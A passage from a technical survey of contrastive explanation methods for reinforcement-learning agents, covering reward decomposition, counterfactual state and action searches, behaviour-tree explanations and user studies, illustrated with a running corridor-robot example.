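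*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce a method in which the agent learns a separate action value for each type of reward. Many reward functions already add together different types of reward. One for the video game Dota 2 sums more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth, but a standard agent receives only the total.

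### Splitting the total

If the reward is a sum over a set of types *C*, the action value is too:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a)\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

Here *Q_c* is the total discounted reward of type *c* that the agent expects. To explain why the agent preferred the fact, *a_P*, to the foil, *a_Q*, the program subtracts one set of values from the other:

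$$\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_P)-Q_c(s,a_Q)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this list a reward difference explanation. Positive entries are advantages of the fact and negative ones are disadvantages. For the corridor robot, the two lists are:

| Reward type | Right minus Left | Right minus Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | +1 |
| Time | −2 | +2 |
| Bumps | +3 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +3 |

With ten or more types, a list like this can overwhelm people. The program can shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If *d* is the total size of the disadvantages, the advantages to report are

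$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

If several sets are equally small, the program picks the one with the largest sum. It can find this set by adding advantages one at a time, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds *d*.

Against Left, the only disadvantage is time, so *d* is 2. The advantage in bumps is 3, which is enough by itself.

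A second set, MSX⁻, contains the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. The program removes the smallest advantage from MSX⁺, adds up the rest, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds this sum. For the robot, removing the only advantage leaves 0, so MSX⁻ contains only time. The explanation for choosing Right over Left is therefore that the lower risk of bumps outweighs the longer trip.

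The method leaves out more when there are more types of gain and loss. Suppose an action has advantages of 6, 3 and 1 over another action and disadvantages of 5, 2 and 0.5. The disadvantages add up to 7.5, so the program needs the advantages of 6 and 3 to outweigh them. It includes the disadvantages of 5 and 2 to show why the 3 is needed, since together they exceed the 6 alone. The explanation leaves out the advantage of 1 and the disadvantage of 0.5.

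The definition is slightly inconsistent when applied to "Why not Wait?". Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are empty when the fact has only advantages. But the formula requires the advantages to add up to more than *d*, which is 0 here, and an empty set adds up to 0. The program would therefore have to report one advantage, and the tie-break would select time. Neither version includes the risk of a refused delivery, so the full list is more useful for this foil.

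The result also depends on how the designers divide the reward into types. If they had combined time and bumps into one type called "cost", the answer about Left would be only that Right has 1 less "cost", which hides the trade-off. If they had instead made bumping into each of the eight people a separate type, Right would have seven advantages of 0.5 and two disadvantages, 2 for time and 0.5 for the person on the right. The shortest sufficient explanation would then list six people.

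### Learning parts that match the policy

The separate values are useful as reasons only if they describe what the agent will go on to do. Those from an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), don't, because HRA learns each value as if the agent were pursuing only that goal. Suppose the corridor robot is about to enter the junction. HRA would estimate a gain of 10 for the delivery, a loss of 2 for time (by going Left) and a loss of 0.5 for bumps (by going Right). These add up to 7.5, but no action is worth more than 5.5.

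Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule, decomposed reward Q-learning. After each step, the two methods move *Q_c* towards these targets:

$$\text{HRA:}\quad r_c+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')$$

$$\text{Decomposed Q-learning:}\quad r_c+\gamma Q_c(s',a^{+}),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s',a')$$

The second rule uses the same next action, *a*⁺, for every type of reward. This is the best action overall. For the robot about to enter the junction, *a*⁺ is Right, and the three values add up to 5.5. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

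One experiment compared the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where the correct values could be calculated. A neural-network version of the paper's method learned the best policy, and its separate values had almost no error. HRA got stuck in the cell below the treasure, repeatedly walking into a wall. Collecting the treasure ends the run, and HRA's values showed that it avoided doing so because it predicted that any other action would still let it collect some gold from the cliffs first. It never collected the gold, because the policy it actually followed kept it at the wall.

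A third method, drSARSA, learns the values of the policy the agent follows during training, when it still tries random actions. These values therefore include losses from mistakes the agent won't make after training, though this made little difference in Cliffworld. Reducing the random actions would bring the values closer to those of the final policy, but the agent would then learn less about the alternative actions.

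In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, the explanations revealed a problem with a successful agent. The game's designers had added small "shaping" rewards, for things like slowing down and approaching the pad, to make learning easier. Near the ground, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most, these rewards almost entirely determined the agent's choices. The separate values also revealed a bug in the HRA agent, which predicted large positive totals from penalties that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. Its small early errors grew as later updates built on them.

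These examples show that reward decomposition can help an expert debug an agent. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* develops this use and extends the method to actor-critic agents, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value.

### Predicting features instead of rewards

Some reward functions can't be divided usefully. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft 2, the agent gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so the only possible reason for any choice is a better chance of winning. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, get around this by having people name features of the future that matter, such as damage to each base. The agent then calculates its action values in two steps:

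1. One neural network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes a given action and then follows its own policy.
2. A second network, the combining function *C*, turns those predictions into an action value.

$$\hat Q(s,a)=C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Here *Q̂_F* is the list of predictions. The agent's preferences depend on the predictions, and the predictions depend on what the agent prefers to do later, so the agent has to learn both together. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and *C* adds them up.

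These predictions are part of the agent's actual calculation because it derives the action value from them. Lin and colleagues contrast this with the simulations of van der Waa and colleagues, which can show real differences between two futures even when those differences played no part in the agent's preference.

A large difference in a feature may still have little effect on the action value. If *C* is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution is the difference multiplied by its weight. If *C* is more complicated, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Lin and colleagues then use integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from the foil's predictions to the fact's and averages the effect of each feature along the way:

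$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\Big(x^Q+\alpha\,(x^P-x^Q)\Big)\,d\alpha,\qquad \hat Q(s,a_P)-\hat Q(s,a_Q)=\sum_i\theta_i\,(x^P_i-x^Q_i)$$

*x^P* and *x^Q* are the predictions for the fact and the foil, and θᵢ is the average effect of feature *i*. The contributions always add up to the difference in action value, so a program can use them as before to find a minimal sufficient explanation.

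The total is exact, but how the method divides it is partly a convention. Suppose the corridor robot is noisy and loses an extra 0.01 for each second of the trip multiplied by the number of people it passes. It loses 0.4 on the right (40 seconds, one person) and 1.4 on the left (20 seconds, seven people), so Right is better by 1. Integrated gradients averages over trips between these two, with 30 seconds and four people at the midpoint. It attributes +1.8 to passing fewer people and −0.8 to taking longer. Changing the number of people first and then the time would give the same total of 1 but divide it into +1.2 and −0.2, while the opposite order would divide it into +2.4 and −1.4.

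### What the explanations revealed

Adding the predictions didn't make the agents perform worse. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they did about as well as standard agents over 10 training runs each. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 features won almost every game against the opponent it trained with. A standard agent that also had to pass its information through 17 numbers, but didn't predict named features, consistently failed to learn.

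In one Lunar Lander state, the rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent fired its main engine. The reasons changed with the foil:

- Against the left engine, which would have made the rotation worse, the better prospect of landing was enough to explain the choice.
- Against doing nothing, velocity was enough.
- Against the right engine, which was worth almost as much, the slight preference came from the distance to the pad and the position of the right leg.

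Other examples revealed mistakes. In Cart Pole, the agent pushed the cart left when it was near the right edge, mainly to avoid leaving the track. When Lin and colleagues mirrored that state, putting the cart near the left edge, the agent still pushed left, now mainly because of the pole's angle. It had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

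In Tug of War, players buy buildings that produce troops for the top or bottom half of the map. In one game against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent faced a large attack at the bottom. It could afford to defend itself, but it bought only one building there and lost the base. Lin and colleagues compared this choice with buying six buildings in the same area. The agent had predicted that six buildings would defend the base better, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later at the top. Its training opponent had never beaten it with an attack like this one.

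Another version of the agent used 131 features, so the shorter explanations were essential for understanding it quickly. Some of its predictions were impossible, such as a negative number of surviving troops, so an explanation can account exactly for the agent's preference and still contain false predictions about the game.

Lin and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the method and left user studies for later work, so the examples don't show how often an explanation reveals a mistake. Other researchers have tested how well people do with reward bars, which show the separate values in a chart.

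### Naming the reasons in advance

For both methods, someone usually has to choose the reward types or features before training. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that giving hand-made features to a neural network is controversial. But they argue that such features are often easy to obtain and that the alternative, highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the agent, can be hard to interpret.

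A consideration can appear as a separate reason only if it has its own named part in the reward decomposition. Amitai and colleagues, who show reward bars beside their paired driving runs, trained cars with rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and a penalty for collisions. Their decomposition had three parts, one for each positive reward, so the risk of a crash had no bar of its own.

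*TalkToAgent* avoids retraining by using a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each part of the reward separately. It then simulates the agent and adds up each part. In a test with four connected water tanks, the agent controlled two pumps to keep two of the tanks at their target levels. The breakdown showed that the agent first concentrated on the second tank and then reduced the errors in both. The method requires the original reward code and a simulator, and as with any rollout, the result may not match what the agent learned to expect.

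*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the action value by time instead of by type, so it doesn't need named rewards. If the corridor robot passes the person on the right during the first 20 seconds, Right is worse than Left by 7 in those 20 seconds and better by 8 in the next 20. Right's overall advantage is still 1, but the explanation mostly reflects when the parcel arrives and contains no reference to the crowd.

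Even well-chosen types can hide differences in behaviour. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that policies can have the same expected total for every objective and still behave differently. If the robot could take either of two corridors of equal length with one person in each, every entry in the reward difference would be 0, even if one corridor led through a room where people were sleeping.

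### Why the estimate is what it is

"Going left has a higher expected loss from bumps" explains the robot's preference, but not why it expects so many bumps. The robot might have bumped into people there before or learned about crowds somewhere else.

*D'BEAST* (2026) explains why a driving agent rejected a foil by identifying bad experiences in the agent's training log, then tests the explanation by removing them. If they were the reason, the agent should now choose the foil and not some third action. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences should leave the decision unchanged. A further control removes ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the foil. The paper illustrates the mechanism on six small problems, with one training run and one example for each, which is too few to show how reliable it is.

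Another approach is to test which parts of the situation affect the estimate. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a survival game. The researchers changed one part of the agent's observation at a time and recorded how its estimate of future reward changed. The value the agent gave to a visible diamond depended on whether it had the iron pickaxe needed to collect it, and the value it gave to water depended on how thirsty it was. This shows what the agent has learned about the game, but it concerns the value of a situation rather than the difference in value between two actions.

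*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) adds that a feature can influence a prediction of the agent's reward without influencing what the agent does. So even if the robot's estimate depends on the number of people in the left corridor, one fewer person there might not change its choice.

The estimates are likely to be least accurate for foils, as with the predictions that Ruggeri and colleagues tested. Suppose the robot has made ten trips down the left corridor and bumped into someone six times, when the average for ten trips is 3.5. It would estimate that Left is worth only 2, and would explain that Right saves 5.5 in bumps when it really saves 3. If it then stops going Left, it will never correct the error. Overestimating Left is less of a problem, since the robot would go Left more often and discover the error.

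### Agents that don't follow their values

These explanations all assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest value. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for agents built on language models. They trained simple models, called probes, to estimate the relative values of actions from the language model's internal activity. The agents had to find their way across a small grid or buy a product from a simulated shop.

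On the grid, the probe identified the best action but the agent chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the language model. The reverse happened in at most 1.8% of states. In the shop, the probe picked the better of two products but the agent chose the worse one in 39.8% to 43.9% of cases. For those choices, a reward difference calculated from the probe would favor the action the agent rejected.

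A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Changing the model's activity in the direction the probe identified had limited and inconsistent effects on its choices. A different change, based on how the activity naturally varies with the value of an action, worked better and raised one agent's average score in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. The three language models were fairly small and dated from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The results still show that finding values inside an agent isn't enough to explain its choices.

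### When the reward itself needs explaining

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's preferences to score responses. Its score is usually a single number with no named parts to compare. *reward-lens* (2026) divides the difference between two responses' scores among the network's layers. These contributions add up exactly to the difference, but they don't correspond to anything a reader would recognise in the responses.

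He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to explain in words why one response scored higher than another. The higher-scoring response is the fact and the lower-scoring one is the foil. One reason might be that the higher-scoring response breaks a process into ordered steps. To test this, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reason is correct, the lower-scoring response's score should rise and the other's should fall. He, Wu and colleagues train the explainer to prefer reasons that pass both tests.

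They tested three reasons for each of 300 new pairs of responses. The table gives the percentage that passed both tests for three reward models. The last two columns are for the same small explainer, Qwen3-4B, before and after it learned from the test results.

| Reward model | Reasons from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
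| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback clearly helps, but more than half of the reasons still fail at least one test. Some failures may come from the rewriting, since it's hard to add one feature to a response without changing anything else. Reasons that pass may also explain only part of the difference in score, unlike the entries in a reward difference, which always account for all of it.

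He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for bad reasons. RM-Mistral's included repetitive padding and more certainty than the content justified. They then trained the reward models on examples in which the worse response had one of these features. RM-Mistral's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. FsfairX's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8, compared with 74.8 for ordinary data.

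These explanations are about the reward model's preference between two finished responses. A language model trained on the reward model's scores may have learned to write in ordered steps because they earned more reward, but it doesn't necessarily use the scores when it writes. Explaining why it chose one response rather than another would require evidence about the language model itself.

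## What would have to be different for the agent to choose the alternative?

A reward difference can show that a lower risk of bumps outweighed a longer trip, but not how empty the left corridor would have to be for the robot to choose it. Showing that requires a state-based contrast. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods of this kind, though more have appeared since.

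### Finding the nearest state

Many states would make the agent choose the foil, and most of them have little to do with the situation the person asked about. The usual approach is to look for the one closest to the actual state *s*. If *d* measures the distance between two states and *a_Q* is the foil, the problem is a constrained minimisation:

$$s^{*}\in\arg\min_{s'}\;d(s,s')\quad\text{such that}\quad\pi(s')=a_Q$$

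If *n*, the number of people on the left, is the only variable that can change, the robot goes Left when *n* is four or less, as before. The nearest such state has *n* = 4, a distance of 3 from the actual state.

There are more answers if the number of people on the right, *m*, can change too. Left is worth 8 − 0.5*n* and Right is worth 6 − 0.5*m*, so the robot goes Left when *n* − *m* is below 4. It is now 6, so it has to fall by 3. Three people could leave the left corridor, three could join the right one, or the change could be split between the two. Four states are therefore equally near: 4 people on the left and 1 on the right, 5 and 2, 6 and 3, or 7 and 4. A program might select only the states that change a single feature, because they are easier to describe, but the first and last both do.

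Which state is nearest depends on the choice of units as well. The robot would also go Left if the right corridor took 51 seconds instead of 40. If a second counts as much as a person, this state is 11 away and the program does not select it. If the program measures time in tens of seconds, the distance is 1.1 and this state becomes the nearest.

In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) leave such choices to the user, who decides which features describe a state. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus 1 for each category that differs, such as colour. The program starts from the actual state and changes one feature by one step at a time, checking all the states at distance 1, then those at distance 2, and so on. It only needs to know which action the policy would choose in each state, not how the agent calculates it.

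This search looks for any change of action, not a change to a particular foil. For the corridor robot, it would find the four states above even if the person had asked about Wait. If waiting still means passing one person, the nearest state where the robot waits has 12 people on the left and 8 on the right. In that state, Left and Right are worth 2.0 each, and Wait is worth 2.5.

Elashkin and Grumberg also map what they call a robustness region, which contains every state the search can reach without the agent's action changing. In a taxi game, a fully trained agent picked up its passenger in a region of only three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. A region this small is appropriate because a pickup is possible in only one place. When the same agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. Halfway through training, the agent had driven the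 wrong way from that position, and the region contained only that state. In another game, moving an agent by one cell was enough to stop it going forward. A small region can therefore mean either that the agent is precise or that its policy is fragile, and someone who knows the task has to judge which.

### When the nearest state is out of reach

The difference between two states' features can be a poor guide to how many steps apart they are. If two people walk from the left corridor to the right one, leaving five people on the left and three on the right, the robot goes Left. This state is at distance 4, further than the four "nearest" states, but reaching it takes only two people changing corridors. The state with a 51-second right corridor may be even nearer in some units, but the robot can't make the corridor longer.

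The programs that generate altered game images can produce impossible states. For example, the survey includes a picture of the game with Ms Pac-Man missing.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would choose the foil. They score each sequence *A* on three measures, all of which should be low:

$$R=|A|,\qquad F=1-\prod_{i}\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(s_i,\cdot)\big)[a_i],\qquad S=1-P\big(\pi(s')=a_Q\big)$$

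- **Reachability**, *R*, is the number of actions in the sequence.
- **Fidelity**, *F*, is low if the agent itself would be likely to take those actions. Suppose an agent would have gone to a door if it had picked up the red key, but it prefers the blue one. The explanation is true, but it gives a misleading picture of how the agent behaves.
- **Stochastic uncertainty**, *S*, is the chance that the agent won't choose the foil after the sequence, because something else in the environment has changed in the meantime.

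The fidelity score penalises long sequences a second time, because softmax turns action values into probabilities and gives some probability to every action, even if the agent always takes the best one. At the junction it would give Right a probability of 0.71, Left 0.26 and Wait 0.04. Three such choices in a row would have a combined probability of 0.35, and so a fidelity score of 0.65, even though the agent would certainly make all three.

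RACCER adds the three measures, using weights the designers choose, and explores a tree of possible futures. In each round, it picks a promising or little-explored state, simulates every action from there and scores the results. After 300 rounds, it discards the states in which the agent wouldn't choose the foil and returns the best-scoring state that remains.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a generative network, on two small games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon, but trees and walls can grow back and block its shot. In the other, it crosses a frozen lake where a move can fail.

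| | Dragon: generative network | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: generative network | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method returned a state | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| State was possible in the game | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent would choose the foil there | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

RACCER's two rows of 100% follow from its design, since it only visits states the game allows and discards those that don't lead to the foil, so the network's results are more informative. About half of the network's explanations were false, because the agent wouldn't have chosen the foil in the state they described. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the method did poorly because its designers built it for images.

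RACCER returned nothing for 123 of the 500 questions about the dragon game. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never have taken the foil action. For example, if the dragon is at the right-hand edge, there is never a reason to move left. In the other 43, an answer existed but the search missed it. On the lake, it missed only 5 out of 400. "No state found" can therefore mean that the agent would never choose the foil or that the search was too short, and someone reading the explanation can't tell which.

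Searching for reachable states is also slow. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tested the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. RACCER took 191 seconds per explanation. Replacing its tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best sequences so far, cut this to 35 seconds. The generative network took less than a millisecond, after more than half a day of training, but 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold.

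All the methods found an answer for 99% of the states in this test, but the test was easy to pass because any change in the agent's action counted, even moving nine bicycles instead of ten. The reachable states were also not very close to the originals. RACCER's differed in 31% of the 38 features, or about 12, and the faster version's differed in 57%. An explanation that changes 12 features at once doesn't show which of them changed the agent's choice.

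### Changing what happened earlier

RACCER looks for states that could come next, but a person may want to know what should have happened earlier. For example, if the corridor robot had taken the lift instead of the ramp, it might have reached the junction before a meeting ended and the left corridor filled up. Gajcin and colleagues include a version of RACCER that goes back several steps and changes the agent's actions until they lead to a state in which the agent makes a different decision.

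*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) uses earlier actions to explain failures. In its example, a car crashes into the vehicle ahead. The car would have been safe in the lane to its left or right, so both are valid counterfactual states. But another vehicle was blocking the way to the left lane, and the final state alone doesn't show that the car could only have reached the right one.

ACTER takes the last *k* actions before the failure and looks for a similar sequence that avoids it. The new sequence has to work with the same luck as the original, which means that the other cars behave as they did. ACTER then compares the successful sequences on four measures:

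- how much the actions differ from the original ones
- how many actions change
- how likely the sequence is to work if the other cars behave differently
- how recent the changes are

The last measure reflects evidence that people prefer to imagine changes to recent events. It is more useful to hear that the car should have slowed down a moment earlier than that it should never have entered the street. The score is

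$$\frac{2}{k(k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[a_{n-i}\neq a^{*}_{n-i}\big]$$

where *i* counts the steps back from the failure and **1** is 1 if the action changed and 0 otherwise. With *k* = 5, changing the last action costs 1/15 and changing the earliest costs 5/15. (The paper's formula leaves out the factor *i*, without which every change would cost the same, but the reported scores only make sense if it is there.)

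These aims can conflict, since changing more actions may make a crash less likely. RACCER combines them into one score. ACTER instead returns a set of sequences, none of which is worse than another on every measure, so the user can choose between, say, braking and changing lanes.

In 1,000 simulated drives, the agent crashed 247 times. For 89% of the crashes, ACTER found changes to some of the last five actions that would have avoided the crash. The best of five simpler methods did this for 53%. Those methods could change only one action, while ACTER changed an average of 1.5, so some of its advantage comes from being able to change more actions. Its sequences had an 85% chance of working in different traffic, compared with 61% to 76% for the other methods.

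The results were less convincing in a second test, where an agent grows a tomato plant. ACTER found a way to prevent all 62 plant deaths, often just by harvesting sooner. But its reported chance of success in different weather was zero, as it was for the simpler methods that found an answer. The paper's text nevertheless describes ACTER as the best on this measure in both tasks.

Unlike the other methods in this section, ACTER shows which actions would have prevented the crash, even though the agent might never choose them. This could help someone decide when to take the wheel, but it doesn't show which states would lead the agent itself to brake.

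### Reading the answer off a written plan

If a programmer wrote down an agent's reasons, a program can look up what separates the chosen action from the alternative. In Winikoff's coffee example, only two of the agent's six reasons for getting its own staff card explain why it didn't take a colleague's.

The two actions first differ at the choice of card, so the method filters out reasons that apply to both cards and reasons for choices higher up the agent's tree of goals.

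| Reason in the full answer | Where it comes from | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | A goal that both cards serve | No |
| A staff card was available | A condition for kitchen coffee | No |
| Ann was not in her office | The choice of where to get coffee | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The choice of where to get coffee | No |
| It had its own card | A condition for using its own card | Yes |
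| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | The choice of card | Yes |

The filter also removes the conditions that made earlier actions possible. Winikoff justifies this on the grounds that someone who asks about this action was presumably not surprised by the earlier ones.

The two remaining reasons suggest what would have to be different. Without its own card, the agent would have taken a colleague's, because one was available. It would also have taken a colleague's if its preference had been reversed. But reversing a reason doesn't always lead the agent to choose the foil. Ann's absence helps explain why the agent didn't go to her office, yet if she had been in, the agent might still have preferred the kitchen. A program would have to rerun the plan with the change to find out.

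A filter can only make an answer shorter, so Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers were than full ones. He generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two answers for every action and every valid foil. The typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer once the full answer had more than about 10 reasons, so the filter removed more reasons as full answers grew. This makes sense, because a bigger tree adds many reasons unrelated to the point where the two actions diverge. Winikoff separately tested whether people prefer the shorter answers.

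### Behaviour trees

Many robots use a behaviour tree, which repeatedly checks conditions and runs actions in a fixed order. Some nodes run their branches in order until one fails, and others until one succeeds. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a robot that shows people a sequence of symbols and asks them to repeat it from memory. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it didn't show the sequence again.

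The explanation has two parts. The "reason set" contains what was true, here that the user's frustration level was 0.8. The "counterfactual set" contains what would have led the agent to choose the alternative, here a level of 0.7 or lower. The caregiver learns from the two sets which fact mattered and how much it would have had to change.

To find these sets, the program turns the behaviour tree into a causal model and adds what the designers know about the situation, such as how a person's attention affects their response time. It then changes one variable at a time, recalculates everything that depends on it and checks whether the robot would choose the foil. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then groups of three, up to a limit. In the corridor example, if only the numbers of people can vary, no single change makes the robot wait, so the program would try pairs and find that it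 takes at least 12 people on the left and 8 on the right.

Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one variable, checking whether the robot behaved differently, and asking the program to explain any difference. With randomly generated trees, the change affected the robot's behaviour in 687 of 1,800 cases, and the explanations always included the variable responsible. The same was true of all 196 cases from the memory exercise in which behaviour changed, where explanations took about half a second on average.

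A search that tries every single change should get a perfect score as long as the causal model is right, because undoing the change restores the original behaviour. The test shows that the search works, but not that it would still work if the designers had left something out of the model. The method also assumes that the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true of a physical robot. And it can return too many answers. In the memory exercise, it gave almost 10 on average and as many as 37.

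Two language models, given the same information as text, named the right variable in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Both were small models that ran on a single computer, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Teams of agents

When several robots work together, one might not do a task because another hasn't done something first. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) answer questions such as why robots 2 and 4 don't do task C when only task A is complete. Their program simulates the team many times and finds the runs in which those robots did complete task C. It then looks for the smallest set of conditions present in those runs but missing from the situation in the question.

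Each robot acts on what it can observe, and the robots have no shared clock. The records show the order of each robot's own tasks, but not always whether another robot's task came before or after them. If the program can't determine whether task B came before task C, it outputs that task B "may" need to be complete. Otherwise it outputs that task B must be complete.

This wording is accurate about the order of events but misleading about their causes. The program never completes task B in a simulation to see whether robots 2 and 4 then start task C. If the team usually happens to finish B early, B could appear in the answer without having any effect on C. Changing one thing and running the system again, as Love and colleagues do, would show whether B has an effect.

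### Changing the policy

It is also possible to keep the situation as it is and change the agent. Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its average total reward, *J*, to a chosen level. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for

$$\arg\min_{\pi}\;\big|J_{\pi}-R_{\text{target}}\big|+k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

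π₀ is the original policy, *R*_target is the chosen level, and *D*_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. A larger *k* keeps the new policy closer to π₀.

Rachum and colleagues give the example of a car that tends to crash. To crash less, the car might need to slow down instead of speeding up when another vehicle is close ahead, with almost no change to its policy elsewhere. They also warn that several changes may be equally small, and the method could find any of them. When the target is far away, the second term makes it harder for the policy to reach it, so COUNTERPOL regularly replaces π₀ with the latest version. The final policy is therefore close to the previous version but not necessarily to the original, and a smaller change might have worked.

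### What each kind of contrast can reveal

An outcome-based contrast shows whether the alternative would have been worse, while a state-based contrast shows what the agent's choice depends on. An agent can be behaving sensibly by one test but not by the other.

A second corridor robot might have trained in a building where the busy corridors had red floors and the quiet ones had grey floors. It learned to avoid red floors and ignores people. At the usual junction, the left corridor has seven people in it and a red floor, so the robot goes Right. Simulated trips show that Left would have saved 20 seconds but caused seven times as many bumps, so the robot made the better choice and nothing about the comparison looks wrong. Its reward differences might look fine too, if it has learned to expect bumps wherever the floor is red.

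The fault appears when the state changes. This table compares the two robots when the right corridor is unchanged, so Right is worth 5.5.

| Left corridor | Value of Left | Original robot | Floor-colour robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red floor, 7 people | 4.5 | Right | Right |
| Red floor, empty | 8.0 | Left | Right |
| Grey floor, 7 people | 4.5 | Right | Left |
| Grey floor, 4 people | 6.0 | Left | Left |

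Removing people has no effect on the floor-colour robot, but changing the floor to grey sends it straight into the crowd. Real agents can have similar faults. Gajcin and Dusparic mention earlier work in which counterfactual states helped people recognise game-playing agents that relied on pixels the researchers had inserted into the image.

The search has to be able to change the floor colour without changing the crowd, though. If the designers left floor colour out of the features, the program can't vary it. RACCER would also have trouble, because nothing the robot does at this junction will change the floor colour. Reachable states suit someone who wants advice on what to do next, but states that would never occur can be better for finding out what a policy depends on. Allowing only combinations that appeared in training would also hide the problem, because in that building the floor was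 grey only when the corridor was quiet. The program would change both together, and a person would probably assume that the robot was responding to the crowd.

Now suppose the original robot moves to a building where people step aside, so the chance of bumping into each person is 1% instead of 5%, but the robot still acts on the old estimate. The state-based contrast, that it would go Left if four or fewer people were there, still describes its policy accurately. But in simulated trips through the new building, Left is worth 7.3 and Right only 5.9, so the robot is taking the worse route. Only the simulated trips show this, because the robot's own action values still put Right ahead by 1.

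## Do contrastive explanations help people understand an agent?

Overall, contrastive explanations have raised people's trust in an agent and sometimes helped them diagnose why it acts as it does, but people don't consistently prefer them, and there is little evidence that they help people predict an agent better than full explanations do. Experiments have measured all four of these outcomes, and the results can differ between measures within a single study. For example, someone who asks the floor-colour robot why it didn't go Left might hear that going Left would have caused more bumps. They could like that answer, trust the robot more because of it, and correctly predict that it will go Right again tomorrow, without realising that it responds to the floor and not to people.

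### Which explanations people prefer

Results from an early pilot survey suggested that shorter explanations might not be better. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid with the monster and asked which one better helped them understand the agent. People said they preferred explanations that gave plenty of information and covered the agent's strategy rather than a single action. Some examples were contrastive and others listed every consequence, but the paper doesn't report which kind people chose. The grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, and the researchers suspect this made explaining a single move seem trivial.

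Winikoff's participants read about two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. At the end, they saw a full and a contrastive explanation for every situation and rated which they preferred. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust didn't match.

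| Situation | What the system did | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Which explanation people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to make pancakes | Took the ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| The ingredients are in a bowl and there is no mixer | Mixed them by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| One side of the pancake is ready | Flipped it with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
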